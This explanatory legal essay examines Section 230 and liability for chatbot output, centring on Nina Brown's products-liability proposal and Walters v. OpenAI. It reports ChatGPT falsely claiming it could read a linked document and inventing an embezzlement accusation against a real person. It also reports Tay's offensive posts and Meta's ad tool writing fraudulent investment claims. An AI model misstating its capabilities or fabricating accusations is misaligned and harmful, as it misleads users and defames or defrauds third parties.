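# Nina Brown on Section 230 and liability for what generative AI produces

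## Section 230 and Brown's reading of it before chatbots

Section 230, a US statute of 1996, protects websites, social networks and other online services from many lawsuits over what other people post on them. When a customer writes a defamatory review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the site that hosts the review. The statute is harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot composes its answers and does not simply pass on a stranger's post. Cistulli writes in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that whether the statute protects AI-generated content is a novel question for the courts.

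Nina I. Brown holds the Meredith professorship, a chair for excellence in teaching, at Syracuse University's Newhouse School of Public Communications, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's profile *Nina Brown*. She practised law before teaching communications law there, according to the Newhouse School's *Nina Iacono Brown*. In 2023 she proposed that people defamed by a chatbot should sue under products liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. Her 2017 and 2021 articles deal directly with Section 230, but they concern content that users post on social media, not machine-generated text.

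### The statute and its three questions

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a case about a message board. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libelous post. Prodigy had deleted some other posts for offensiveness and "bad taste", and the court thought this made it like a newspaper publisher. Its competitor CompuServe had escaped a similar claim in 1991 because it had no chance to review the material before it went online. So a service that moderated some posts was worse off than one that ignored them all. Prodigy, which was receiving over 60,000 posts a day, told the court it would stop deleting posts if deleting any made it liable for all of them.

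Section 230(c)(1) spares services that choice. No provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". The first term is broad and may cover an internet provider such as AOL or a website where people post messages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability of Interactive Computer Service for Violating the Fair Housing Act*. Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

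Out of this wording courts have made a three-part test. Judge William Orrick set it out in the Northern District of California's *Fields v. Twitter* (2016), following an earlier appeals court decision, *Barnes v. Yahoo!*:

- Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
- Does the plaintiff's claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
- Did another information content provider supply the information?

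The defendant is protected only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher does not depend on what the claim is called. Defamation is the standard example, but courts have also applied the statute to negligence, assault and sex-trafficking claims. They ask whether the duty the defendant allegedly breached comes from its role as a publisher. In *Barnes*, Yahoo lost its protection on one claim because it had allegedly promised a woman that it would remove explicit photographs of her and then didn't. A duty to keep a promise does not come from being a publisher, even when the promise is to take down a post.

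### When a website helps to create the content

Since a person can be responsible for content "in part", a user and a website can both be information content providers for the same text. The leading case on when a website becomes one is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, which involved a site for people looking for flatmates. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski (2008) wrote the majority opinion for an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

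Roommates.com, which had about 150,000 active listings, required people to complete a questionnaire before they could search listings or post one. It asked for their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live in the household, along with their preferences on the same points. Subscribers chose most of their answers from drop-down menus. The site displayed the answers on a profile page and used them to filter search results and email alerts, so a man who had identified himself as gay would get no alerts about rooms whose owners accepted only straight men. The questionnaire ended with an empty box headed "Additional Comments". Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that all of this broke laws against housing discrimination.

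The court held that Roommates.com had no immunity for asking its questions, because it had written them itself. It also had no immunity for the profile answers, because it had forced subscribers to choose among options it had drafted. The same was true of its search and email system, which hid listings by the same criteria. Roommates.com kept its immunity for the "Additional Comments" box, even though some subscribers used it to demand tenants of a particular race, because the site had asked an open question and published whatever people wrote.

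These results differ because of how the court defined "development". In a loose sense, the word could cover almost anything a website does with content, which would leave nothing of the immunity. Kozinski therefore limited it to "materially contributing to" the content's "alleged unlawfulness". An editor who fixes the spelling of a user's message stays immune, but one who deletes "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal a painting has produced the libel and is liable for it like any other author. An ordinary search engine contributes nothing unlawful when a user types in "white roommate", because it only offers what the court called neutral tools.

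Three judges dissented in part. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that the majority had confused whether the site had broken housing law with whether it was immune from suit. Her objection has some force, because it is hard to decide whether a website contributed to the unlawfulness of something without forming a view of what made it unlawful, and immunity is supposed to be decided first. The majority replied that close cases should be resolved in the website's favor, or else sites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawsuits claiming that they had somehow encouraged their users. Losing Section 230 protection means only that a defendant has to fight the case on its merits, and the majority sent the question of whether Roommates.com had violated the Fair Housing Act back to the trial court.

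### Suing Twitter over a terrorist attack

Brown's first work on Section 230 arose from a problem in which nobody accused the platform of writing anything. On November 9, 2015, Anwar Abu Zaid, a Jordanian police captain, smuggled an assault rifle into a police training center in Amman and killed five people. Two of them, Lloyd "Carl" Fields Jr. and James Damon Creach, were American contractors. The terrorist group ISIS claimed responsibility for the attack.

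In January 2016 Fields's widow sued Twitter under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets Americans injured by international terrorism recover three times their damages. Creach's family later joined her. Related provisions make it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a terrorist organization, a term that covers services and communications equipment. The families alleged that Twitter had given such support by letting ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on its network, where the group had an estimated 70,000 accounts by December 2014. They did not allege that Abu Zaid had ever used Twitter.

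Orrick dismissed this version in August 2016 because it treated Twitter as the publisher of what ISIS had posted. The families then rewrote the complaint to claim that Twitter was wrong to give ISIS accounts at all, whatever anyone later did with them. They argued that giving someone a tool is different from supervising its use, and that many people open Twitter accounts without ever posting.

The rewritten complaint also failed. Orrick held in November 2016 that deciding who gets an account is publishing. Twitter could refuse accounts to ISIS members only by looking at something they had expressed, even if just a user name such as @ISIS_Media_Hub, so the policy the families wanted would depend on content. He noted that a rule refusing every fifth applicant would be content-neutral, but the families weren't asking for such a rule. He also noted that more than half of the new complaint still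 described what ISIS had posted and how little Twitter had done about it. He treated private messages as publishing too, because in defamation law even a communication to one other person is a publication.

The families had cited *Doe v. Internet Brands*, in which a woman sued a website for failing to warn her that two men were using it to find rape victims. Section 230 did not bar that claim because the site could have warned its users without removing or policing anyone's posts. Orrick distinguished the case because Twitter could avoid the liability the families wanted to impose only by monitoring and excluding users.

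The families had also shown no link between Twitter and the shooting, and this decided the appeal. Writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *Fields v. Twitter*, Judge Milan Smith (2018) held that the Anti-Terrorism Act requires at least some direct relationship between the defendant's acts and the injury. At most, the families had alleged that Twitter helped ISIS to grow. The panel affirmed the dismissal on that ground alone and declined to reach Section 230. Goldman (2018), in *Twitter Didn't Cause ISIS-Inspired Terrorism*, regretted that the judges had "completely sidestepped" the statute, though he expected the causation ruling to defeat most similar suits anyway. Orrick's reading of Section 230 therefore remained one trial judge's view, neither approved nor rejected on appeal.

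### Brown's argument of 2017

Brown reached the same conclusion as Orrick. Her *Fight Terror, Not Twitter* (2017) examined the material support suits when there was almost no scholarship on them. In a summary of the project for her school, she argued that claims blaming a network for allowing certain people to use it are "akin to the publishing function" that Section 230 protects, and that courts should dismiss them. She acknowledged that this went further than courts usually had, since they had traditionally applied the immunity to the content that third parties post rather than to what those parties do.

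Brown called the platforms' response to terrorists "lacking" and thought that they might have an ethical duty to keep their networks safe. But she doubted whether such a duty should lead to civil liability for an attack.

Twitter's lawyers made the same argument on appeal. In *Brief for Defendant-Appellee Twitter, Inc*, Flanagan, Waxman and colleagues (2017) contended that decisions about whom to let speak on a platform are publishing decisions. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, agreed that the *Fields* suit should fail but called it "wrongheaded" to dismiss it under Section 230. Its author wrote that, on Orrick's logic, Twitter would be immune from civil liability even if it gave an account to the leader of ISIS, knowing who he was and that he planned to use it for violence, and he then called for the assassination of specific people by name.

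The *Lawfare* example weakens one part of Orrick's reasoning. He had said that Twitter could not identify ISIS members without examining their speech, but in the hypothetical Twitter already knows who they are. Brown's version of the argument is stronger, since choosing speakers can be a publisher's function however the publisher learned who they are. But it requires accepting the uncomfortable result that Twitter is immune. Anyone who finds that intolerable has a reason to reject the analogy between choosing users and publishing, at least where the platform knows what a user intends.

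In a follow-up piece for *Slate* in June 2017, however, Brown concluded that a network could lose its immunity if it had earned advertising revenue from the terrorist content. That would not win the case for the plaintiffs, but it would let them avoid an early dismissal and perhaps continue the litigation.

The Ninth Circuit considered a related theory in 2021, in a suit by the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom ISIS gunmen killed in Paris. In *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC* the panel held that Section 230 did not bar claims that Google, the owner of YouTube, had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. Brown had asked about a platform that profits from terrorist content, whereas these claims were about money that allegedly went to the terrorists. The plaintiffs also got less far than she had thought possible. Their revenue claims failed under the Anti-Terrorism Act, partly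 because they had alleged no motive on Google's part beyond enriching itself.

The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* and a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in May 2023. In *Taamneh* it ruled for the platforms under the Anti-Terrorism Act. As Cistulli summarizes the ruling, liability for aiding and abetting requires clear evidence that the defendant helped with specific acts of terrorism, and the plaintiffs had not alleged enough. The parties in *Gonzalez* had argued over whether Section 230 covers YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos, but the Court declined to interpret the statute because the complaint seemed likely to fail under *Taamneh* anyway. Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised AI-generated text at the oral argument, but the decision did not address it. The Court also left open whether choosing users counts as publishing, a question Brown had answered in 2017.

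### Why Brown opposed cutting the statute back

By 2021, Section 230 was under pressure from Congress as much as from plaintiffs. Conservatives complained that platforms censored political views, Democrats complained that nobody held platforms accountable for falsehoods and the exploitation of children, and legislators from both sides proposed amending or repealing the law. In *Regulatory Goldilocks*, Brown (2021) agreed that the platforms were failing. She argued that their rules on harmful content were unclear even to the employees who applied them, and that this vagueness left the platforms free to remove whatever was profitable to remove.

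She nevertheless opposed cutting back the immunity. She conceded that repeal would probably reduce online abuse, but said it would also stifle harmless and even beneficial conversation. A company that faces liability for its users' posts has a strong incentive to remove anything doubtful. The Regulatory Review's *The Social Responsibility of Social Media Platforms*, which summarizes the article, gives comments and product reviews as examples of what users would lose. Brown also objected on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment prevents the government from banning most offensive speech. If Congress made platforms liable for such speech, it would in effect "deputize" them to censor it, thereby regulating speech indirectly.

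Brown's alternative was for the industry to regulate itself collectively instead of each company writing its own rules. Her model was the Advertising Self-Regulatory Council, which advertisers set up in the early 1970s when public distrust of advertising was high. She proposed a Social Platform Regulatory Council with voluntary membership, a diverse board, guiding principles and authority that included the power to penalize platforms that broke its standards. The Regulatory Review reports that she also considered a connection to a government agency crucial for enforcement.

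Brown presumably wanted an agency to back the council because a platform might leave a voluntary council rather than pay a penalty. But the more an agency can do to enforce the council's rules on speech, the closer the scheme comes to indirect censorship, which was her reason for rejecting changes to Section 230.

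## Brown's products-liability proposal and Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Brown turned from users' posts to false statements generated by chatbots. Her article appeared in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* symposium on AI and speech, and *Bots Behaving Badly*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints its introduction. There she says the article covers how chatbots work, why defamation law is hard to apply to them, and how products liability law might help. She does not list immunity, under Section 230 or any other law, among its topics.

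Brown writes that chatbots generate their own content. Section 230 covers only other people's content, so her premise seems to imply that a chatbot's maker has a weak claim to immunity. She does not draw that conclusion in the introduction.

### Why defamation law fits chatbots badly

Automated programs produced harmful speech well before ChatGPT. Brown's examples include Google's autocomplete, which led to defamation suits by suggesting words such as "rapist" and "fraud". Another is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within hours of its launch. In both cases, people wrote the software but didn't choose the words it produced.

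This is awkward for defamation law, where liability depends on what the speaker knew. A person who sues must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact to somebody else, was at fault in doing so, and owes damages for it. To show fault, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, rather than acting out of spite. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that the First Amendment forbids states to drop the fault requirement altogether.

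A court can examine what a reporter knew when she wrote a sentence, but no reporter writes a chatbot's output, and the developers have typically never seen it. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar who reviewed Brown's article for Jotwell in 2024, reports Brown's conclusion that developers will almost never have the intent that courts look for in defamation cases. Brown therefore looks for fault somewhere else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the same point to seek dismissal of the case against it. Its lawyers argued in the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) that a language model has no way of knowing, or recklessly disregarding, whether its output about a particular public figure is true.

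Brown looks for fault in the way the developer built the product. A carmaker can be liable for a badly designed brake without knowing which of its cars will crash, and a developer could likewise be liable for a badly designed chatbot without knowing whom it will defame. Brown offers two versions of this idea. In one, the injured person sues under products liability law instead of defamation law. In the other, the person still sues for defamation, and the court borrows from products liability only to decide whether the developer was at fault.

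### What would make a chatbot defective

The first version has to overcome two objections. One is that a chatbot is not a product. Products liability developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who had relied on its mushroom guide and eaten poisonous mushrooms. Jane Bambauer, who wrote about physical injuries for the same symposium as Brown, argues that developers should not be liable either when a chatbot's mistake resembles a mistake in a book.

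The other objection is the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from using tort law to recover purely financial losses caused by a defective product. Someone defamed by a chatbot may lose clients or a job without suffering any physical injury. According to Jotwell, Brown responds that a chatbot is a product and that the economic loss rule is not a problem. Kaminski writes that readers may find this part of the article "more or less convincing".

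These answers matter much less in the second version. A court can ask whether a developer took reasonable care without classifying its software as a product, and defamation law already compensates people for damage to their reputations.

Both versions depend on what makes a chatbot defective. Brown writes that a design defect could exist if developers built a model "in a way that made it likely to generate defamatory statements". She gives four examples: training a model on data full of falsehoods, favoring sensational content over accurate content, failing to take steps against hallucinations, and failing to test the system.

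"Likely" is vague, since every language model produces some false statements and a popular one answers an enormous number of questions. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) propose a stricter test in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which cites Brown's article. Writing for a clinic at New York University's law school, in support of neither side, they would require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that would have made the model safer and that was feasible and marketable when the developer designed it. Proof that the developer knew its model sometimes hallucinated would not be enough. If it were, they argue, releasing any language model would count as negligence, because many computer scientists think developers can reduce hallucinations but never eliminate them.

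They also find a precedent for the test in defamation law. Courts already judge a newspaper partly by whether it made the checks that responsible newspapers make before publishing. Asking whether a developer used its industry's normal safeguards applies the same idea at an earlier stage.

### The false summary

The brief was for *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that arose from a few minutes of conversation on May 3, 2023. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, a gun-rights group. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened next.

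Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a link. The version he used had no internet access, and its first reply was that it could not read documents. He entered the link again. This time ChatGPT produced a summary of an imaginary lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. When Riehl asked again whether it could read the document, the answer was yes, and the summary now named the defendant as Mark Walters.

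Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". Riehl had been his friend for more than a decade and knew he had never been the foundation's treasurer. Riehl had also already seen a press release about the real lawsuit, but he testified that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT might be describing a different case against Walters, using files that weren't public. He searched online for the accusations and found nothing, and the case number in ChatGPT's answer belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. The head of the foundation then told him the story was "completely made up". The next day Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts, and neither got an answer that mentioned Walters.

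Riehl never published the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation on June 5, 2023, without first asking for a correction.

### OpenAI's defenses and the ruling

A company with a plausible immunity defense would normally raise it early, because immunity can end a case before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. OpenAI made no Section 230 argument in its 2023 motion to dismiss. It argued instead that nobody could have taken the output as fact, that OpenAI had not "published" it, that there was no actual malice, and that the Georgia court had no jurisdiction. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) rejected these arguments without giving reasons. OpenAI also did not invoke Section 230 in its summary judgment brief later that year.

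OpenAI had strong defenses under ordinary defamation law and little need to test a new one, so its failure to raise Section 230 should not be read as an admission that the law does not cover ChatGPT. In disputing publication, OpenAI maintained that ChatGPT is a drafting tool, that its terms of use make the user the owner of the text, and that giving Riehl his own draft was no more a publication than running a spellchecker. If the user were the author, OpenAI would also have the start of a Section 230 argument that the text came from someone else. OpenAI used the point only to deny publication, and by the time of the summary judgment motion it had moved the publication defense to a footnote.

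Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, given the warnings on the site and his own experience of ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, also stresses Riehl's admission that he had not believed the output.

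The second ground was fault. Walters was a public figure and had no evidence of actual malice. He would also have lost under the negligence standard, because he had not shown what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He mainly argued that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", since no amount of care could satisfy it. The third ground was that Walters could recover no damages. He had conceded at his deposition that he wasn't claiming any harm, and he had told friends that the publicity was "massive".

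The reasoning about warnings is the part most likely to matter in other cases, and it is open to doubt. Clay Calvert, writing for the Washington think tank AEI, sees a benefit in it because it encourages AI companies to disclose their products' problems. But Musser and colleagues had warned the court that treating a disclaimer as decisive would amount to blanket immunity for the whole industry. They quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that a newspaper can't escape libel suits by printing a front-page notice that it sometimes gets things wrong. They also noted that OpenAI advertises its models' accuracy, and that ChatGPT first refused to read the document but then said it could. Cason did not rely on the disclaimers alone, though, and the case would have been harder if the reader had known neither Walters nor how ChatGPT tends to behave.

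### Would Brown's questions have changed the result?

Walters would almost certainly have lost on these facts under products liability too. If he had used it only to prove fault, he would still have lost on the first and third grounds, which do not concern design. A separate products liability claim might have avoided the first ground, because a warning does not usually excuse a danger that a reasonable redesign would have removed, so OpenAI's disclaimers would have counted for less. But such a claim also requires an injury, and Walters said he had none.

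Brown's proposal could have made a difference on the issue of fault, but Cason was already asking something like Brown's question. *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that the judge found OpenAI had used reasonable care "in designing and releasing ChatGPT". She based this on the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations and on its warnings. An expert for OpenAI had testified that the company trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusted them using human feedback, and that no developer had eliminated errors of this kind. Walters offered no expert. None of Brown's four examples of a defect matches anything he proved.

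A better-prepared plaintiff might have focused on the point at which ChatGPT stopped refusing. It first replied, correctly, that it could not open the link, but it produced a summary when Riehl entered the same link again. An expert could have considered whether any design feasible in spring 2023 would have kept the model from summarizing documents it hadn't received. That would be the kind of specific alternative design Musser and colleagues had in mind, although they thought it unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the output. The plaintiff would also have had to rely on the techniques of the time. The brief mentions OpenAI's o1, which makes fewer errors because it works through a problem in steps before answering, but OpenAI announced it in September 2024, more than a year after Riehl's conversation.

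Evidence like this is expensive, and it may favor the largest companies. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* argues that OpenAI more or less sets the standard for its own industry and will therefore usually meet it, while smaller developers may not. The reasonable alternative design test reduces this problem somewhat, because a plaintiff can point to a safer design that a competitor used or that was merely practicable, but it doesn't reduce the cost of experts.

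Goldman considered the lawsuit too weak to offer much guidance about later ones, and he was right. Stronger claims may not produce rulings either, because companies may settle them. Brown told the *New York Times* in 2025 that she expected technology companies to try to settle some, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*

### Public figures and actual malice

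Even a well-documented design defect might not have been enough for Walters, because as a public figure he had to prove actual malice. A design defect claim depends on whether the developer's choices were reasonable, whereas actual malice depends on what the developer knew or suspected. Jotwell describes Brown's proposal as "a sort of hack" for getting around that requirement, and Kaminski doubts that the Supreme Court would allow it.

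Her main reason is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about a man convicted of threatening a singer in online messages. The Court held that the state had to prove something about the speaker's own state of mind, not just that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking the law. Kaminski thinks the Court's reasoning may leave room to move away from specific intent for AI, but she regrets that Brown doesn't discuss the problem.

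*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) strengthens the objection. In that case, the Court refused to let a public figure avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead of defamation. Courts would probably also reject a public figure's attempt to avoid the rule by relabeling a defamation claim as a products liability claim. Private individuals are in a much better position because they need to prove only negligence, and a design defect is close to a form of negligence. But when a false statement concerns a matter of public interest, *Gertz* requires actual malice for punitive damages and for damages that the law presumes without proof. A private plaintiff who shows only bad design can therefore recover only for losses she can prove, which may be small if a single user saw the statement.

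Public figures might still be able to prove actual malice from a developer's own conduct. OpenAI argued that Walters had to identify a particular employee who knew the output was probably false, and added in a footnote that a claim over "a computer output" could almost never meet the standard. Musser and colleagues replied that the precedents behind this argument had assumed a human author. They suggested that a developer could act with reckless disregard by training a model on posts from 4chan, a message board notorious for conspiracy theories about politicians, while knowing the posts were full of damaging falsehoods about particular people.

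Their other example is a developer that ignores a complaint. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statements that he had been convicted of bribery, and the company began filtering them out. If OpenAI had refused to do so after receiving credible notice, they argue, a court could have inferred actual malice from any repetition.

Under Volokh's own proposal, which he calls "notice-and-blocking", a company that learns its model is producing a specific falsehood about someone would have to block that falsehood. Kaminski describes this as a new form of liability that starts from Brown's use of products law. For public figures, it has an advantage over Brown's version because a company cannot plead ignorance of a false statement once it has been told about it. But it does nothing about the first occurrence, which may be the one that makes someone lose a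 job. It would not have helped Walters, who told OpenAI about the error only by suing and who knew of no repetition.

Volokh also considers holding developers liable for negligent design, and he takes seriously the worry that this would discourage innovation. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he notes that other industries have raised the same worry and that courts have generally allowed design defect claims against them anyway. The theory is that people injured by a new product shouldn't have to bear the cost of its development, and that the threat of liability pushes companies to make their products safer. But he accepts that the worry might justify a statutory immunity for AI companies.

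## Who provides the content when a model generates it

OpenAI never asked the *Walters* court to decide whether Section 230 covers ChatGPT. If a company does raise the statute in a similar case, the argument will mostly concern the last part of the three-part test, whether somebody else provided the information. A chatbot's maker runs an online service, and a defamation suit plainly treats it as a publisher or speaker. Who provided a generated sentence is much less clear. It could be the company that built the model, the user who typed the prompt, or the people who wrote the training text. Several of them can be responsible at once, and the company loses its protection if it made a material contribution.

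### The case against immunity

Eugene Volokh argues in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that a suit over a chatbot's libel treats the company as the publisher of its own information. Congress chose to protect companies that carry other people's messages, he writes, but not companies that create messages no third party expressed. A program that turns text containing no accusation into a false accusation has contributed materially to the libel.

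Volokh argues that a language model can provide content even though it learned all its words from other people, since humans learned theirs that way too. Courts have held that a blogger who reposts someone else's defamatory text is immune, but a blogger who took single words from many web pages and arranged them into a new libel would not be. Volokh sees no reason to treat a program differently. He also points out that when a user posts a libel on a website, the victim can at least in theory sue the user, but if a chatbot invents the libel and its maker is immune, there may be nobody to sue.

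Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, also concluded in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect ChatGPT, because ChatGPT helps create its output. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* quotes his warning that, without this protection, companies facing lawsuits over such output would "narrow the scope and scale of deployment dramatically".

In *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots*, McCarty Carino (2023) interviews Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with the Democrat Ron Wyden. Cox said the statute assumes that whoever creates content is liable for it, and that a chatbot undoubtedly creates some original content. Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a law decades after its passage, so Cox's opinion matters mainly for its reasoning, which is close to Volokh's.

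Justice Gorsuch's remark at the *Gonzalez* argument is weaker evidence than it first appears. He said that artificial intelligence generates poetry and polemics, that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it is not protected, but he was restating a lawyer's argument. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) quotes him as then saying "let's assume that's right" before he turned to YouTube's recommendations. His list of verbs comes from the statute's definition of the software that online services may provide, and "digesting" is useful to AI companies because a chatbot that summarizes web pages could be said to digest them.

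### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, who then worked for a technology industry group, wrote the *Techdirt* article in reply to Perault. She relies partly on cases about search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a federal appeals court held that Google was immune for the snippets of text it automatically displays with search results, because the text came from the pages it had found. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a trial court applied the same reasoning to search terms that a search engine suggests. Miers argues that ChatGPT's answers likewise consist entirely of third-party information that an algorithm has processed.

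Miers also relies on the user's prompt. ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody asks for something, and it doesn't encourage unlawful requests. She therefore compares ChatGPT to the "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com, for which the site kept its immunity. When a reader asked in the comments about models that produce ideas found nowhere in their training data, she conceded that the argument about remixed content wasn't her strongest and said her best argument was that the user who writes the query creates the content.

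That argument works only when the user supplies the unlawful part, as some subscribers did in the Roommates.com box. In *Walters*, the accusation of embezzlement first appeared in ChatGPT's reply. The search engine cases don't help much either, because a snippet reproduces words from a page somebody else wrote.

Miers also has practical reasons for wanting immunity. Small developers could not afford many lawsuits, and people might coax a chatbot into saying something unlawful so they could sue over it. She accepts that a company would probably lose its protection if it programmed a chatbot to give particular unlawful answers.

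In *Authorbots*, published in the same symposium as Brown's article, law professor Derek Bambauer and computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu (2023) defend a narrower immunity. They expect Section 230 to protect chatbot makers in many cases, because most courts treat restating or summarizing other people's claims as ordinary publishing. But they think a company is probably responsible for an accusation that has no basis in its chatbot's training data. Volokh, citing their essay, accepts that a program that accurately restates its sources may be immune. Of these writers, only Miers would extend the statute's protection to pure hallucinations.

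Proof could be difficult even where they agree. Bambauer and Surdeanu note that ChatGPT does not track where its answers come from, so nobody can tell directly whether it repeated a claim or invented the same one by chance. They expect courts to treat an answer as retrieved if a nearly identical statement is in the training data. Since Section 230 is a defense, the company would presumably have to find that statement.

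They also thought immunity desirable because few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously. That was a more persuasive reason in 2023 than it is now.

### Why design may decide the answer

Henderson and colleagues doubt that one answer can cover all generative AI. A basic language model, which writes new text by imitating patterns in its training data, is unlikely to be immune in many cases. A system that can only quote existing pages has a much better claim to immunity because it resembles a search engine.

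Many chatbots fall between these extremes. They retrieve documents and write an answer based on them, which can include claims that none of the documents contain. Even a system that only quotes its sources can mislead. The authors mention one that was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. The selection reversed the website's meaning, and they think a court might refuse immunity for that reason.

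Brown's most troubling point is that Section 230 could favor training methods that give a company less control over what its model learns. Companies hire contractors to write sample answers and refine a model's responses, which usually makes the model safer but also makes its output look more like the company's own speech. Ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction pose less legal risk, but users can manipulate a system that learns from them, as they did with Microsoft's Tay.

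### One accusation, four versions

An invented example, adapted from the four possibilities that Bambauer and Surdeanu discuss, illustrates these arguments. A former patient falsely claims on a web page that a dentist named Ellis bills insurers for fillings she never did. Somebody asks a chatbot about Ellis, and it quotes the claim word for word and links to the page. This version favors immunity because the patient supplied the accusation.

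If the page instead says that investigators cleared Ellis of fraud, but the chatbot's summary says that they found fraud, the chatbot has added the libel to a subject it took from the page. The company is then like Kozinski's editor who deletes the word "not", so this version favors Ellis. A Munich court applying German law took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt, the summaries had tied two publishers to scams by drawing connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, and the court treated the summaries as Google's own content.

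If no page accuses Ellis and the chatbot invents the fraud allegation, her position is even stronger, because the only other possible provider of the content is a user who asked an innocent question.

In the hardest version, the user types that Ellis committed fraud and asks the chatbot to turn this into a review. If the chatbot only corrects the grammar, the company has a good claim to immunity because the user provided the accusation. If it adds that Ellis targeted elderly patients, the company looks responsible for that new detail. Bambauer and Surdeanu knew of no case about a prompt that led a chatbot toward a libel. They thought a court might hold the company partly responsible or call the chatbot a neutral tool.

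Brown's premise that chatbots generate their own content suggests that the company is a provider of that content when its chatbot distorts a source or invents an accusation. The premise is less helpful when the chatbot quotes a source or lightly edits it. One of Brown's examples of a design defect, training a model on data full of falsehoods, also fits awkwardly with the immunity arguments. If such a model accurately repeats a libel from that data, someone else wrote it first, and even Volokh thinks the company may be immune.

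### Advertisements that Meta's software wrote

*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* came close to the version in which the user supplies the falsehood and the software rewords it. The plaintiffs had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock, after advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led them to WhatsApp groups where supposed advisers recommended it. In some of the advertisements, well-known people, including Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, appeared to endorse the groups. The shares rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week in January 2025, while the scammers' associates were selling 240 million of them. The price then fell to 15 cents. The plaintiffs said they had lost more than $300 million.

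They sued Meta, which owns all three services, over the tools it gives advertisers. One chooses an advertisement's format and layout, and another mixes the advertiser's pictures, text and audio into new combinations. A third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write text and make or alter images. The complaint alleged that the scammers used the tools to produce at least 86 variations of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

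Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything unlawful. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on March 24, 2026, holding that Section 230 does not protect a company that is "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text in the advertisements". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his opinion.

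Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative he wanted an advertisement asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced advertisements with that question, but it also wrote new lines, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and lines promising steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg called the new language patently fraudulent and wrote that, although it would not have existed without "inspiration from the scammers", it was "still the creation of Meta".

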